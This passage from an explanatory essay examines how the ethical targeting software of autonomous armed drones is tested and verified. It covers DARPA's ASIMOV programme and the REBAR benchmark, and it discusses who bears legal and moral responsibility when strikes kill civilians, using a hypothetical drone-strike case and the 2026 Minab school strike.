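If four drones take two steps each, those steps can happen in 2,520 different sequences. With five steps each, there are about 12 billion. Model checkers reduce the work by treating sequences with the same effect as one, and designers can also help by keeping the function small.

A proof covers only what the specification covers. An engineer can prove that Drone 4 never releases a missile after its permit expires, but the proof holds only if the drone's clock is right. The camera software is harder to verify because nobody can write an exact specification of what a child looks like in a grid of pixels, so engineers can't prove that the software recognizes children correctly. They can sometimes prove something narrower, such as that a slight change in brightness never changes the label on a given picture, but that label may still be wrong.

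DARPA (2020) described an earlier programme, Assured Autonomy, that was developing mathematically verifiable tools for vehicles with learned components. The tools were meant to provide assurance during operation as well as at the design stage. On Drone 4, that might mean a monitor that blocks use of the weapon when the camera's pictures differ too much from those in the tests, for example after the first snow.

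### Measuring the inputs

Testers need separate error rates for launchers and harmless lorries, because software that finds no launchers can still have high overall accuracy. If one lorry in 100 carries a launcher, software that never flags any lorry is 99% accurate. The detector from the earlier examples, which finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other lorries, is only 95% accurate. A contract might require at least 88% accuracy, the minimum in the armoured-vehicle example by Akay and colleagues, and the software that never flags a lorry would meet it. The software in that example also has a target precision of 85%, so 15 of every 100 objects it labels as targets are something else.

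Simulators can produce fog, crowds and blocked views thousands of times without endangering anyone. Field trials are slower, but they can show whether the simulator is too easy. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 5% of harmless lorries in simulation, but 24 of 200 real ones (12%) when testers park them under tarpaulins. If one lorry in 100 carries a launcher, the higher error rate lowers the chance that a flagged lorry carries one from 16% to about 7%. Some trials should also use the whole network, because strikes that are each within the limits can exceed them when combined.

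### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA funds a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), which aims to measure in numbers how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act ethically in it. The programme produces tests and, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, does not develop autonomous systems or their algorithms.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), planned two 12-month phases. It suggested readiness levels like those engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. It also set targets for the benchmarks' coverage, the share of scenarios a benchmark can measure, of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. The targets for repeatability, how consistently a benchmark scores similar scenarios, were 68% and 95%.

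DARPA's call counts a scenario towards coverage if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error", but a benchmark can give a wrong result without outputting an error. A benchmark that gave every system level 5 in every scenario would never output an error, and would therefore cover every scenario. It would also look perfectly repeatable in DARPA's worked example, which counts how many of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score. Elsewhere the call defines repeatability as returning the correct level, but testing that requires knowing the correct level without relying on the benchmark.

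DARPA wanted to measure how weapons reason about difficult attacks, rather than how well their software recognises objects. Bidders had to propose "test ports", points where testers can read a system's intermediate results. Testers could give Drone 4's function a correct report of six people beside the lorry and see whether the drone holds fire. This is a good way to find out whether a mistake comes from the rules or the camera, but a high score for reasoning is weak evidence of safety in a street where the report may be wrong.

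DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts on 19 December, awarded to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The contractors chose different approaches. CoVar represents scenarios and a commander's intent as knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), which its technology chief called "a new mathematics of ethics" in Military Embedded Systems. Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned a test environment, guided by a language model, that makes scenarios ethically harder step by step. Deane-Peter Baker leads the New South Wales team, which works with Arizona State University. He said in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring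 ethical readiness* that international debate had stayed general, while his project would evaluate particular systems.

Two research papers from 2026 give the clearest view of this work so far. Kitware helped write one, and researchers at MIT and Saab wrote the other. Both had DARPA funding, and neither reports a test of a weapon in use.

### How REBAR scores a drone

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from Kitware, presents a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark starts from the Pentagon's five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these into 43 key attributes, such as object detection, and then into 121 behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter for the task. The lowest level consists of 135 observables, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle, which a computer can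 read from the simulator's logs. A language model turns a written description of a scene into simulator settings, and other software varies those settings to make thousands of tests.

The difficulty of each observable depends on the conditions. In the published example for detecting vehicles, the factors are fog, rain, the drone's altitude and hours from solar noon. A table converts each factor to a score from 10 to 100. Fog level 1 scores 20 and fog level 9 scores 100, while an altitude of 500 metres scores 10 and 6,000 metres scores 100. The lowest score becomes the difficulty of the whole test.

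Diller and colleagues set a test's difficulty at the lowest figure among its conditions so that a pass would not certify too much. But this means that a drone flying at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog and heaviest rain faces a difficulty of only 10 if the time is noon, and a failure there counts at the same level as one on a clear day close to the ground. Users can change the table, but as long as the minimum rule stays, one easy condition makes the difficulty low however hard the others are.

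To pass in this example, the software must detect the vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.35 in at least half the camera frames where it is in view. A drone that exceeds the threshold gets a small bonus of at most 4 points.

The scores then move up from observables to behaviours and attributes. At each level, the score is the lowest among the parts that passed. The worked example ignores the bonus and has three observables, here called A, B and C:

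| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, difficulty 30 | Pass | Fail |
| B, difficulty 80 | Pass | Pass |
| C, difficulty 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Behaviour 1, from A and B | min(30, 80) = 30 | 80 |
| Behaviour 2, from C | 50 | 50 |
| Attribute, from both behaviours | min(30, 50) = 30 | min(80, 50) = 50 |
| Confidence | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 ≈ 66.7% |

The final score is the average of the two runs, (30 + 50) / 2 = 40. The final confidence is (100% + 66.7%) / 2, or about 83.3%.

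Failing the easiest test raised the attribute's score from 30 to 50, because the minimum skips failed tests. The failure appears only in the confidence, which fell to two thirds. A drone that failed both A and C every time would score 80 with a confidence of one third, so a buyer who ranked drones by score alone would put it first. Diller and colleagues want to track successes and failures separately, which is reasonable if everyone reads both numbers. But a contract requiring only "a score of at least 40" would reward a supplier for failing easy tests. Counting a failed test as zero would remove that incentive, since the attribute would then score 0 in the second run and the final score would be 15.

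The formula for confidence also gives a different result from the example. It defines confidence as the share of a node's direct parts that have a score. In the second run, both behaviours have scores, so the attribute's confidence should be 100%. The example's figure is two thirds because it is based on observables instead. A programmer who followed the formula would report a final score of 40 with 100% confidence, and the attribute's result would not show the failed test.

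"Confidence" here is a pass rate that weights every observable equally. If a drone passed 134 of the 135 observables and always failed the one about people near the target, its confidence would still be about 99.3%. For a strike in a city, that one result matters more than most of the others, so a buyer needs to see it separately.

### The quadrotor trial

Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, which had to find and report military equipment such as a mobile radar. The drone flew to an area named in an intelligence report, searched it in parallel strips and marked what it found. The 215 simulator set-ups varied in approach direction, amount of cover and number of civilians nearby, which produced 12 levels of difficulty.

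The drone did well at classifying civilians and enemy forces, detecting objects and completing its mission. It did badly at leaving targets unmarked when civilians were close, even at low difficulty. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone could recognise bystanders, but their presence did not affect what it marked. A buyer who looked only at recognition and mission success would have thought it ready. REBAR can also replace the camera software with perfect information from the simulator, which helps engineers tell whether a fault is in recognition or reasoning. The logs it keeps for this purpose could later help investigators establish who was at fault.

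The drone's listed conditions for acting on a target were enough confidence, sightings from several angles and a label that stayed the same from frame to frame. None concerned bystanders, which makes the result less surprising. The trial therefore shows that REBAR can reveal a missing rule. It did not test whether an ethical function with such a rule would follow it, and a drone that reports a target is an easier case than one that decides whether to fire.

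REBAR also has limits that its designers acknowledge. Breaking the principles into observables takes a lot of work by people who understand both robots and the mission. A simulator cannot measure how reliably a physical off switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering.

### Choosing the next test

Simulators can produce far more scenes than anyone can examine. *SEED-SET*, the MIT and Saab paper by Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), uses two statistical models to choose which scene to test next. One predicts measurable results from a scene's settings, such as fire damage from the positions of buildings. The other learns from a person's choices between pairs and predicts which results that person would prefer. The software looks for scenes that would improve either model's predictions or lead to results the person would rate highly.

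Parashar and colleagues tried the method on power grids, drones at fires and traffic routes. They report that it found up to twice as many of the test cases they wanted as other methods did. In these experiments, a language model, GPT-4o, made the choices instead of people. In MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, Parashar says that people become tired and inconsistent after hundreds of scenes. That is a fair reason to use a model, but a model can be consistently wrong about what people want. The researchers still need to test with users whether the chosen scenes help anyone make better decisions.

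Testers of Drone 4 would have to search instead for scenes in which the function permits a terrible strike, so they would tell the language model to prefer the worse outcome in each pair.

Chuchu Fan, who led the MIT work, said that safeguards "can only prevent the things we can imagine happening". Her group's method can find surprising combinations of things that people already measure, but it relies on people listing every relevant measure beforehand. If nobody measures the loss of clean water after a strike, the method will not find that harm, however many scenes it searches.

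To estimate how often the function will fail on ordinary missions, testers need a random sample of the situations the drone will meet. If software searches for hard scenes instead, and the function fails in 12 out of 100, the failure rate on an ordinary mission could be far below 12%.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose Drone 4's function passes all 300 of a set of independent, randomly chosen trials. The chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the true failure rate. If p were 1%, the chance would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. The trials cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a function with that rate would still pass all 300 about 22% of the time.

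If the function passes every trial, testers can estimate the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of trials. They need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is no more than 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is no more than 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, they need about 470 trials in all to support the 1% limit.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers fly 30 times in each of ten streets, and whether the function fails depends entirely on the street. They then have ten independent results instead of 300, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

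The trials must also include the danger being tested for. If children are near the target in only 30 of the 300 trials, only those 30 test whether the function detects them. Even with no failures in those 30, the function could still miss children up to about 10% of the time. Testers can stage more such scenes and report their results separately, as long as they do not present the combined failure rate as the rate for an ordinary mission.

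Large numbers of trials are easy to run in simulation. If 300,000 simulated trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.001%, at 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to the simulator, and the real rate may be much higher if the simulated children are easier to detect than real ones.

### Reviewing the rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, so it can apply to new targeting software even if the missile is old. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 sets no test procedure or deadline. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results.

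Lawyers can review a new type of artillery shell once, because every shell of that type should behave the same way. Deciding what to review in a drone network is harder. If they treat Drone 4 as the weapon, they may never examine the fusion node whose error sends it to the wrong lorry. If they treat the whole network as the weapon, every new member could create a new weapon to review. Four drones and a fusion node, each with three possible software versions, have 243 combinations, and a fifth drone raises that to 729. Drone 3 belongs to an ally, whose lawyers may keep their review secret.

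Orders can change the weapon's behaviour without changing its program. If a commander raises the limit from 1.0 to 3.0 expected deaths, Drone 4 will make strikes that the lower limit would have ruled out. To account for this, reviewers could approve a range of conditions instead of one configuration. They would list the permitted sensors, types of target and places, the highest limits a commander may set, and the error rates the software must stay below. Engineers could make changes within that range after retesting, but any change outside it would go back to the lawyers.

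A weapon can pass a legal review and still have badly chosen rules. Testers can look for these rules by asking lawyers, officers and ethicists to judge a set of cases without seeing the function's answers, then comparing the results. For example, the function might permit a strike with 0.2 expected deaths and 40 expected injuries because its harm limit counts only deaths. If nearly all the reviewers reject the strike, the rule needs changing. In close proportionality cases, reviewers may disagree with one another, so agreement between the function and one panel proves little.

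### Ten-day reviews and retesting

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, lawyers should generally finish their reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. Non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals.

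The memorandum would not apply to Drone 4, which attacks targets on the ground. There is a good case for speed, because a base without defences may lose people while it waits for approval. Ten days may be enough for lawyers to read a complete set of test results, but not for anyone to run many new trials. The exemption for sensors is more worrying. It suits a sensor that only warns people, but in a network a passive sensor can supply the identification that makes a strike possible, as Drone 3's radio receiver does. Much also depends on whether officials count retrained recognition software as a "material change" when the aircraft and its use stay the same.

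Testers should compare each software update with the previous version scene by scene, because an update can be better on average and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version passes 940 of 1,000 test scenes and the new one passes 960. The new version might fix 35 old failures but fail 15 scenes that the old one passed, all of them showing children at dusk. Testers who compare only the totals will see an improvement and miss these failures. They should treat a new failure involving civilians as a reason to stop the update.

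After a change, engineers only have to repeat the checks it affects. If they replace only the controller that proposes strikes, the proof that the governor blocks forbidden ones still holds. If they replace the camera software, the proof still holds, but the 300 clean trials apply only to the old version, so testers have to run a new set. Changing a legal rule or a limit requires another review of the rules, and probably a new proof.

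Engineers can also run the new version on the drones without giving it control of the weapons. If the old and new versions receive the same 2,000 proposed strikes and disagree about 30 of them, people can examine those 30 closely. However, if both versions mistake the same scaffolding poles for a launcher, they will agree, and nobody will examine that case.

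## Who answers in law when civilians are killed

An ethical function can pass every test and still permit a strike that kills civilians. Lawyers then consider separately the legal responsibility of the attacking state, the people who took part, their commanders and the companies that supplied the equipment. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. A state can therefore have broken the law even if no court could convict anyone.

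### The state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation "if the case demands". The article also makes the state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, so it cannot defend itself by blaming a disobedient soldier. It also cannot blame a fault in Drone 4's software, because its forces chose to use the drone.

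A claimant has to show that the state's forces, or people acting on its instructions, carried out the attack and that the attack broke a rule. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to kill civilians. If Drone 2 had enough battery for another pass and nobody sent it, the state may have violated the Article 57 duty to verify the target, even though everyone at the command post honestly believed the tubes were rocket barrels. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake also violates the ban on attacking civilians. If the forces took every feasible precaution and still hit builders, the state may owe nothing.

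In a coalition, each state is responsible for its own conduct. A state that knowingly helps another commit a violation also breaks international law, but that rule does not cover an ally that unknowingly supplies a faulty map.

### The person who commits a war crime

Article 85 of the Protocol lists "grave breaches", which count as war crimes. They include attacking civilians and launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The attacker must act wilfully, and the attack must cause death or serious injury.

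The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), includes similar crimes. Under Article 30, a conviction usually requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

An operator who approves a strike on a lorry knowing that it belongs to a builder commits a war crime under both treaties. An operator who never considers that possibility, although a careful person would have recognised the scaffolding poles, is negligent, which is not enough for a war crime under either. Lawyers disagree about an operator who is reckless, meaning that he knows of a substantial risk and takes it without good reason. He might think there is a 30% chance that the lorry belongs to a builder, for example, and approve the strike without sending Drone 2 to check, although he could.

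The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2003, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, that "wilfully" includes recklessness. In 2009, ICC judges held that Article 30 excludes recklessness. But Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", so lawyers can still argue that recklessness is enough for particular crimes. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) challenges the claim that tribunal rulings make recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general under customary law. Customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding, so tribunal judgments alone cannot settle the question.

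The answer matters more when soldiers rely on software, because they will rarely intend to kill civilians or be sure that they are about to. Even under the wider test, a prosecutor must prove that a particular person was aware of the risk. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. That is reasonable as long as the court also considers other explanations, since an officer who skips a check may have ignored a danger or, with 20 requests waiting, never thought of it.

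### The commander who fails to prevent or punish

A commander who orders a crime is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility applies instead when subordinates commit a crime and the commander does not prevent it or punish them. Article 87 of the Protocol requires states to make their commanders prevent, suppress and report violations. Under Article 86, superiors are liable if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures within their power.

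Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from a failure to control those forces properly. Commanders are responsible only if they knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or refer them to the authorities. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

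The two treaties can give different results for a careless commander. If he received a report on unlawful strikes but didn't read it, he has the information that Article 86 requires. If he never asked for reports, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the "should have known" standard in Article 28.

Both articles apply only if a subordinate has done wrong, and under Article 28 that wrong must be a crime. Drone 4 is not a subordinate in this sense because it cannot commit a crime or be punished. If the operator made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable under Article 28, however poor his supervision was, though he may still face discipline for his own failings. Under the revised American targeting doctrine that NDTV described, commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use, but a doctrine cannot create a war crime.

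### The manufacturer

The ICC tries people, not companies. It could try an engineer as an accomplice, but the main provision on aiding a crime requires help given "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who wrote a poor matching program had no such purpose.

Claims against suppliers usually depend on national law. The armed forces can sue for breach of contract. Injured people can try to show that the product had a defect in its design, construction or warnings, and that the defect caused their injury.

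American military suppliers have two strong defences. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The second defence is that American law bars suits over wartime combat. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims on this ground in 1992, without deciding whether Aegis was defective.

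### Five failures and one missile

At 18:41 Drone 4's missile hits the lorry. The tubes were scaffolding poles. Two builders in the cab die, and so do five people outside a small clinic 40 metres away. Investigators reconstruct what went wrong:

- The ally that flies Drone 3 supplied the district's map of medical sites, which omitted this clinic.
- Drone 4 carried version 11 of the rules. Version 12, issued that morning, forbids a strike unless someone has confirmed in the last day that no protected site lies within 100 metres.
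- The fusion node received a copy of Drone 1's report through the ally's headquarters and counted it as a radio reading from Drone 3.
- The ethical function permitted the strike.
- The operator had 17 seconds to stop it and did nothing.

Intelligence had narrowed the search to streets where one lorry in five carried a launcher. Drone 1 used the detector from the earlier examples, so its report gave an 83% probability that the lorry it saw was carrying a launcher. Counting the report twice raised the figure to 98.9%, above the commander's minimum of 90%. The false radio reading also satisfied the rule that requires two kinds of sensor.

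The function applied version 11 correctly to the information it had. A complete map, the current rules, a correct count or a message from the operator would each have prevented the strike, so all four failures caused the deaths in the ordinary sense. The legal differences between them depend mainly on what people knew and what their duties were.

| Who | What they knew or should have known | What the law could hold them to |
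|---|---|---|
| Partner | Its map officer had received the clinic's address two weeks earlier and forgot to enter it | The ally may answer for its own failure to take precautions if it helped to plan the attack; the officer may face discipline |
| Maintainer | A technician saw a warning that Drone 4's update had failed and cleared it to fly | Discipline or prosecution for neglect of duty under national law; no war crime without the required intent |
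| Designer | The supplier's tests had revealed the double counting, and the supplier did not tell the army | Breach of contract, and perhaps product liability; the missing warning undermines the first American defence but not the combat defence |
| Operator | He was reviewing another drone's request and never opened the picture | Probably no war crime; discipline only if he could reasonably have done both jobs |
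| Commander | He had two reports of failed updates that month and ordered no check before take-off | Discipline for his own failure; command responsibility only if a subordinate committed a crime |
| State | Its forces could have found the clinic, the failed update and the copied report | Compensation under Article 91 if they did not do everything feasible to verify the target |

The operator's legal position could change if investigators found that he had opened the picture and typed "could be scaffolding, letting it run" to a colleague. He would then have known of a substantial risk. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict him if it also decided that his duty to stop unlawful strikes made him liable for doing nothing. The commander could also become liable if he knew or should have known that his operators let doubtful strikes go ahead.

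The supplier's legal position depends on what counts as a warning. If its engineers described the fault on page 312 of a manual, the supplier would argue that the army knew. The army would reply that nobody could be expected to find it there. They would have much less to dispute if a named officer had to respond to a short list of known faults before each new version entered service.

### Accepting responsibility before a mission

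Arkin wanted people to accept responsibility for an armed robot before they sent it out. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor", a program that takes the operator through the mission's rules in five steps:

1. The operator logs in, and the program checks his authority and the date of his last training.
2. He chooses a mission that a commander has already approved.
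3. He reads each obligation to use force, with related cases from the news, and accepts them one by one.
4. He does the same for any prohibition that has changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The program passes the rules to the ethical governor. The people who write those rules or translate them into code also have to accept responsibility for their part.

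In the lorry case, the advisor would have displayed version 12's new prohibition, and the operator would have accepted it. But drone 4 would still have flown with version 11, so the signed record would prove that the operator had agreed to a rule the drone was not applying. A network also needs every armed drone to confirm that it holds the rules the operator has just read.

An operator's typed acceptance of a rule is good evidence that he had a chance to learn it, but it does not decide legal liability. It does not prove that he knew a clinic was missing from the map, and it cannot relieve the supplier of liability for a fault that the supplier concealed. Armed forces may be tempted to treat the acceptance as a full explanation because the operator's signature is easier to find than an error in a map.

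Arkin and his co-authors tested only whether the program displayed the right rules. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios. One was the funeral in the cemetery, and the other followed a video in which an American helicopter crew was told to kill a wounded man. The program displayed the relevant rules in both. The test did not measure whether people who use the advisor break fewer rules.

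The advisor also manages overrides. To release a weapon that the governor has blocked, two authorised people must each enter a code, and the operator must read and tick off every rule he is about to break. The system records the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to omit this kind of override. One person can stop a permitted strike without giving a reason.

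Their logic for combining the two kinds of override has a dangerous flaw if a programmer copies it literally. The weapon can fire when exactly one of two values is true, the governor's permission or the operator's override:

| Governor permits | Operator overrides | Weapon can fire |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator overrides that decision, which locks the weapon. A family then comes out of the flats, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the software still stores the operator's override, the values move from the last row to the second, and the weapon unlocks. A separate stop command that always takes priority would prevent this.

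### What a record must contain

An entry that reads "strike permitted, 18:41" would be of little use to an investigator. A usable record needs at least the following:

| Part of the record | What it must contain | What it would settle in the lorry case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every report the function used, with its picture, time and original observation number | Whether the radio reading was a copy of Drone 1's report |
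| Versions | The rules, map and software on each member of the network, and when someone last confirmed the map | Whether Drone 4 was applying version 12 |
| Reasons | Each condition the software tested, the values it compared and the result | Whether the certainty of 98.9% decided the outcome |
| Approvals | Who accepted, approved, overrode or could have stopped the strike, and what was on their screen | Whether the operator had the picture open |
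| Gaps | Lost messages, failed updates and differences between clocks | Whether anyone received the warning about the update |

The wording of the reasons matters because an investigator needs to know which data the system relied on. "Protected site within 100 metres: no" reads as a fact about the street, although the system only checked a map. With "No protected site on map 11, last confirmed 14 days ago", the investigator can check whether that map was wrong or out of date.

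The record must include regular comparisons between the system's clocks, because even a small difference can make the order of events uncertain. Suppose the operator's screen showed a stretcher at 18:41:20 by the command post's clock, and Drone 4 released its missile at 18:41:26 by its own. If the clocks may differ by ten seconds, nobody can tell whether the operator had six seconds to react or whether the missile had already left when the stretcher appeared.

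Investigators also need the exact version of the software, so they can rerun the decision on the recorded inputs and change one thing at a time. They can add the clinic to the map in one run and remove the copied report in another, to see which change blocks the strike. This is especially useful for trained recognition software, which produces no readable explanation of its results. A supplier that retrains the software every week must keep each old version.

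People with something to hide may want to edit a log, but engineers can make changes detectable by giving each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. A copy held by a legal office outside the unit protects against someone replacing the whole log. Neither measure can restore information that the system never saved, and no log can establish whether the operator understood what he was looking at.

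### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the Pentagon's internal investigation comes from unnamed officials.

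Investigators first had to establish who had attacked the girls' elementary school in Iran. When Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) appeared on 7 March, neither the United States nor Israel had claimed the attack. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, reported that American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. The two allies had divided their targets, and American forces were attacking in the south.

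The timing also matters. An arms specialist who studied images for Stewart and Ali thought several weapons had hit the school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound almost simultaneously. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If missiles hit the school 40 minutes apart, investigators would have to ask what the attackers learned in between and whether they could still have stopped the second strike.

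The school's site had once been part of the Guard compound, but satellite images reviewed by the Los Angeles Times show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and painted play markings by 2018. A United Nations fact-finding mission found no evidence of military use. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, considers its bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects binding on all three. Assuming the school had no military use, he thinks the attack appears to have breached both.

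Accounts differ on what the attackers believed. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still classified as a Guard facility, which was an old designation. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different checks. A recent photograph could have shown that the classification was out of date. To confirm that the commander was present, analysts would have needed newer evidence about him. Even if he was there, the duty to weigh the children's lives would have remained.

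Bloomberg reported that an analyst had recorded the change as early as 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The analyst's note is strong evidence against the state, whose forces had the information and did not use it, but much weaker evidence against an officer who approved the target without seeing the note.

The UN mission found that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, and it classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission needed only reasonable grounds for these findings, whereas a criminal court would need proof of what a particular person knew. If the court followed the ICC's narrower reading of Article 30, knowledge of a substantial risk would not be enough.

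Staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data sources for planning operations. Officials said some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information.

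None of the officials quoted said that Maven chose the school. Someone fed the site into the system with other potential targets, and the site later became a recommended target for the first day. The published accounts do not show who or what recommended it. Investigators could check the system's logs for the answer, and compare the contract with the training to find out what staff had been told about the system's checks. They would need the February version of the system, because Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

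The conduct of senior commanders and officials needs separate examination. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it might not have caught the mistake. An article in Lawfare argued that the inquiry should examine whether the cuts contributed to the attack. That would help explain the failure, but to establish command responsibility, a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone under the superior's control committed an underlying crime.

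### Evidence and compensation for families

Investigators interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although people involved said it had been almost complete for months. A draft law in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but it would not guarantee the victims' families a copy.

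Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy. A full record of the lorry strike would reveal how well Drone 3 detects radio signals and what limits the brigade applies to its attacks. Suppliers also claim trade secrets. But the families need only part of the record to understand what happened. An independent examiner with security clearance could read all of it and tell them which force fired, what it believed the target was, which checks failed and whether anyone could have stopped the missile. Buyers can deal with trade secrets in advance by requiring suppliers to keep old versions of the software and let the examiner inspect them.

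The burden of proof also matters, because relatives of the builders cannot prove what was on a secret map. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmhouse in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the building a military target. Under that approach, a missing record counts against the armed forces that should have kept it.

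Most families never get a court to decide their claims. Article 91 is mainly a rule between states, and courts have generally not let individuals use it to sue. American law excludes claims arising from wartime combat. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so it could prosecute someone over Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the situation to it.

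Governments sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, an average of about $249,000 per person. Article 91 does not require compensation for lawful strikes, but a state can make such payments after them too. The families of the five people outside the clinic would then not have to wait for lawyers to agree on recklessness. But if the state paid them and investigated no further, the fusion node would go on counting copied reports twice.

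## Whether a machine's decision leaves nobody to blame

The missing clinic, the outdated rules and the double counting in the lorry case all resulted from somebody's carelessness. Philosophers worry about a harder case, in which everyone is careful and the machine still does something people would blame a soldier for doing. They call this a responsibility gap. The question is about moral blame, which someone can deserve even if no court could convict them.

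### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign blame for ordinary machines and tools. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

A machine that learns does not fit this pattern, because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but it could not have predicted that particular wait. Some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error.

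Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error or confused order, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
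2. The designers of a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets cannot control or foresee whom it will attack.
3. The commander who sends it out cannot do so either.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame, because nobody can punish it.
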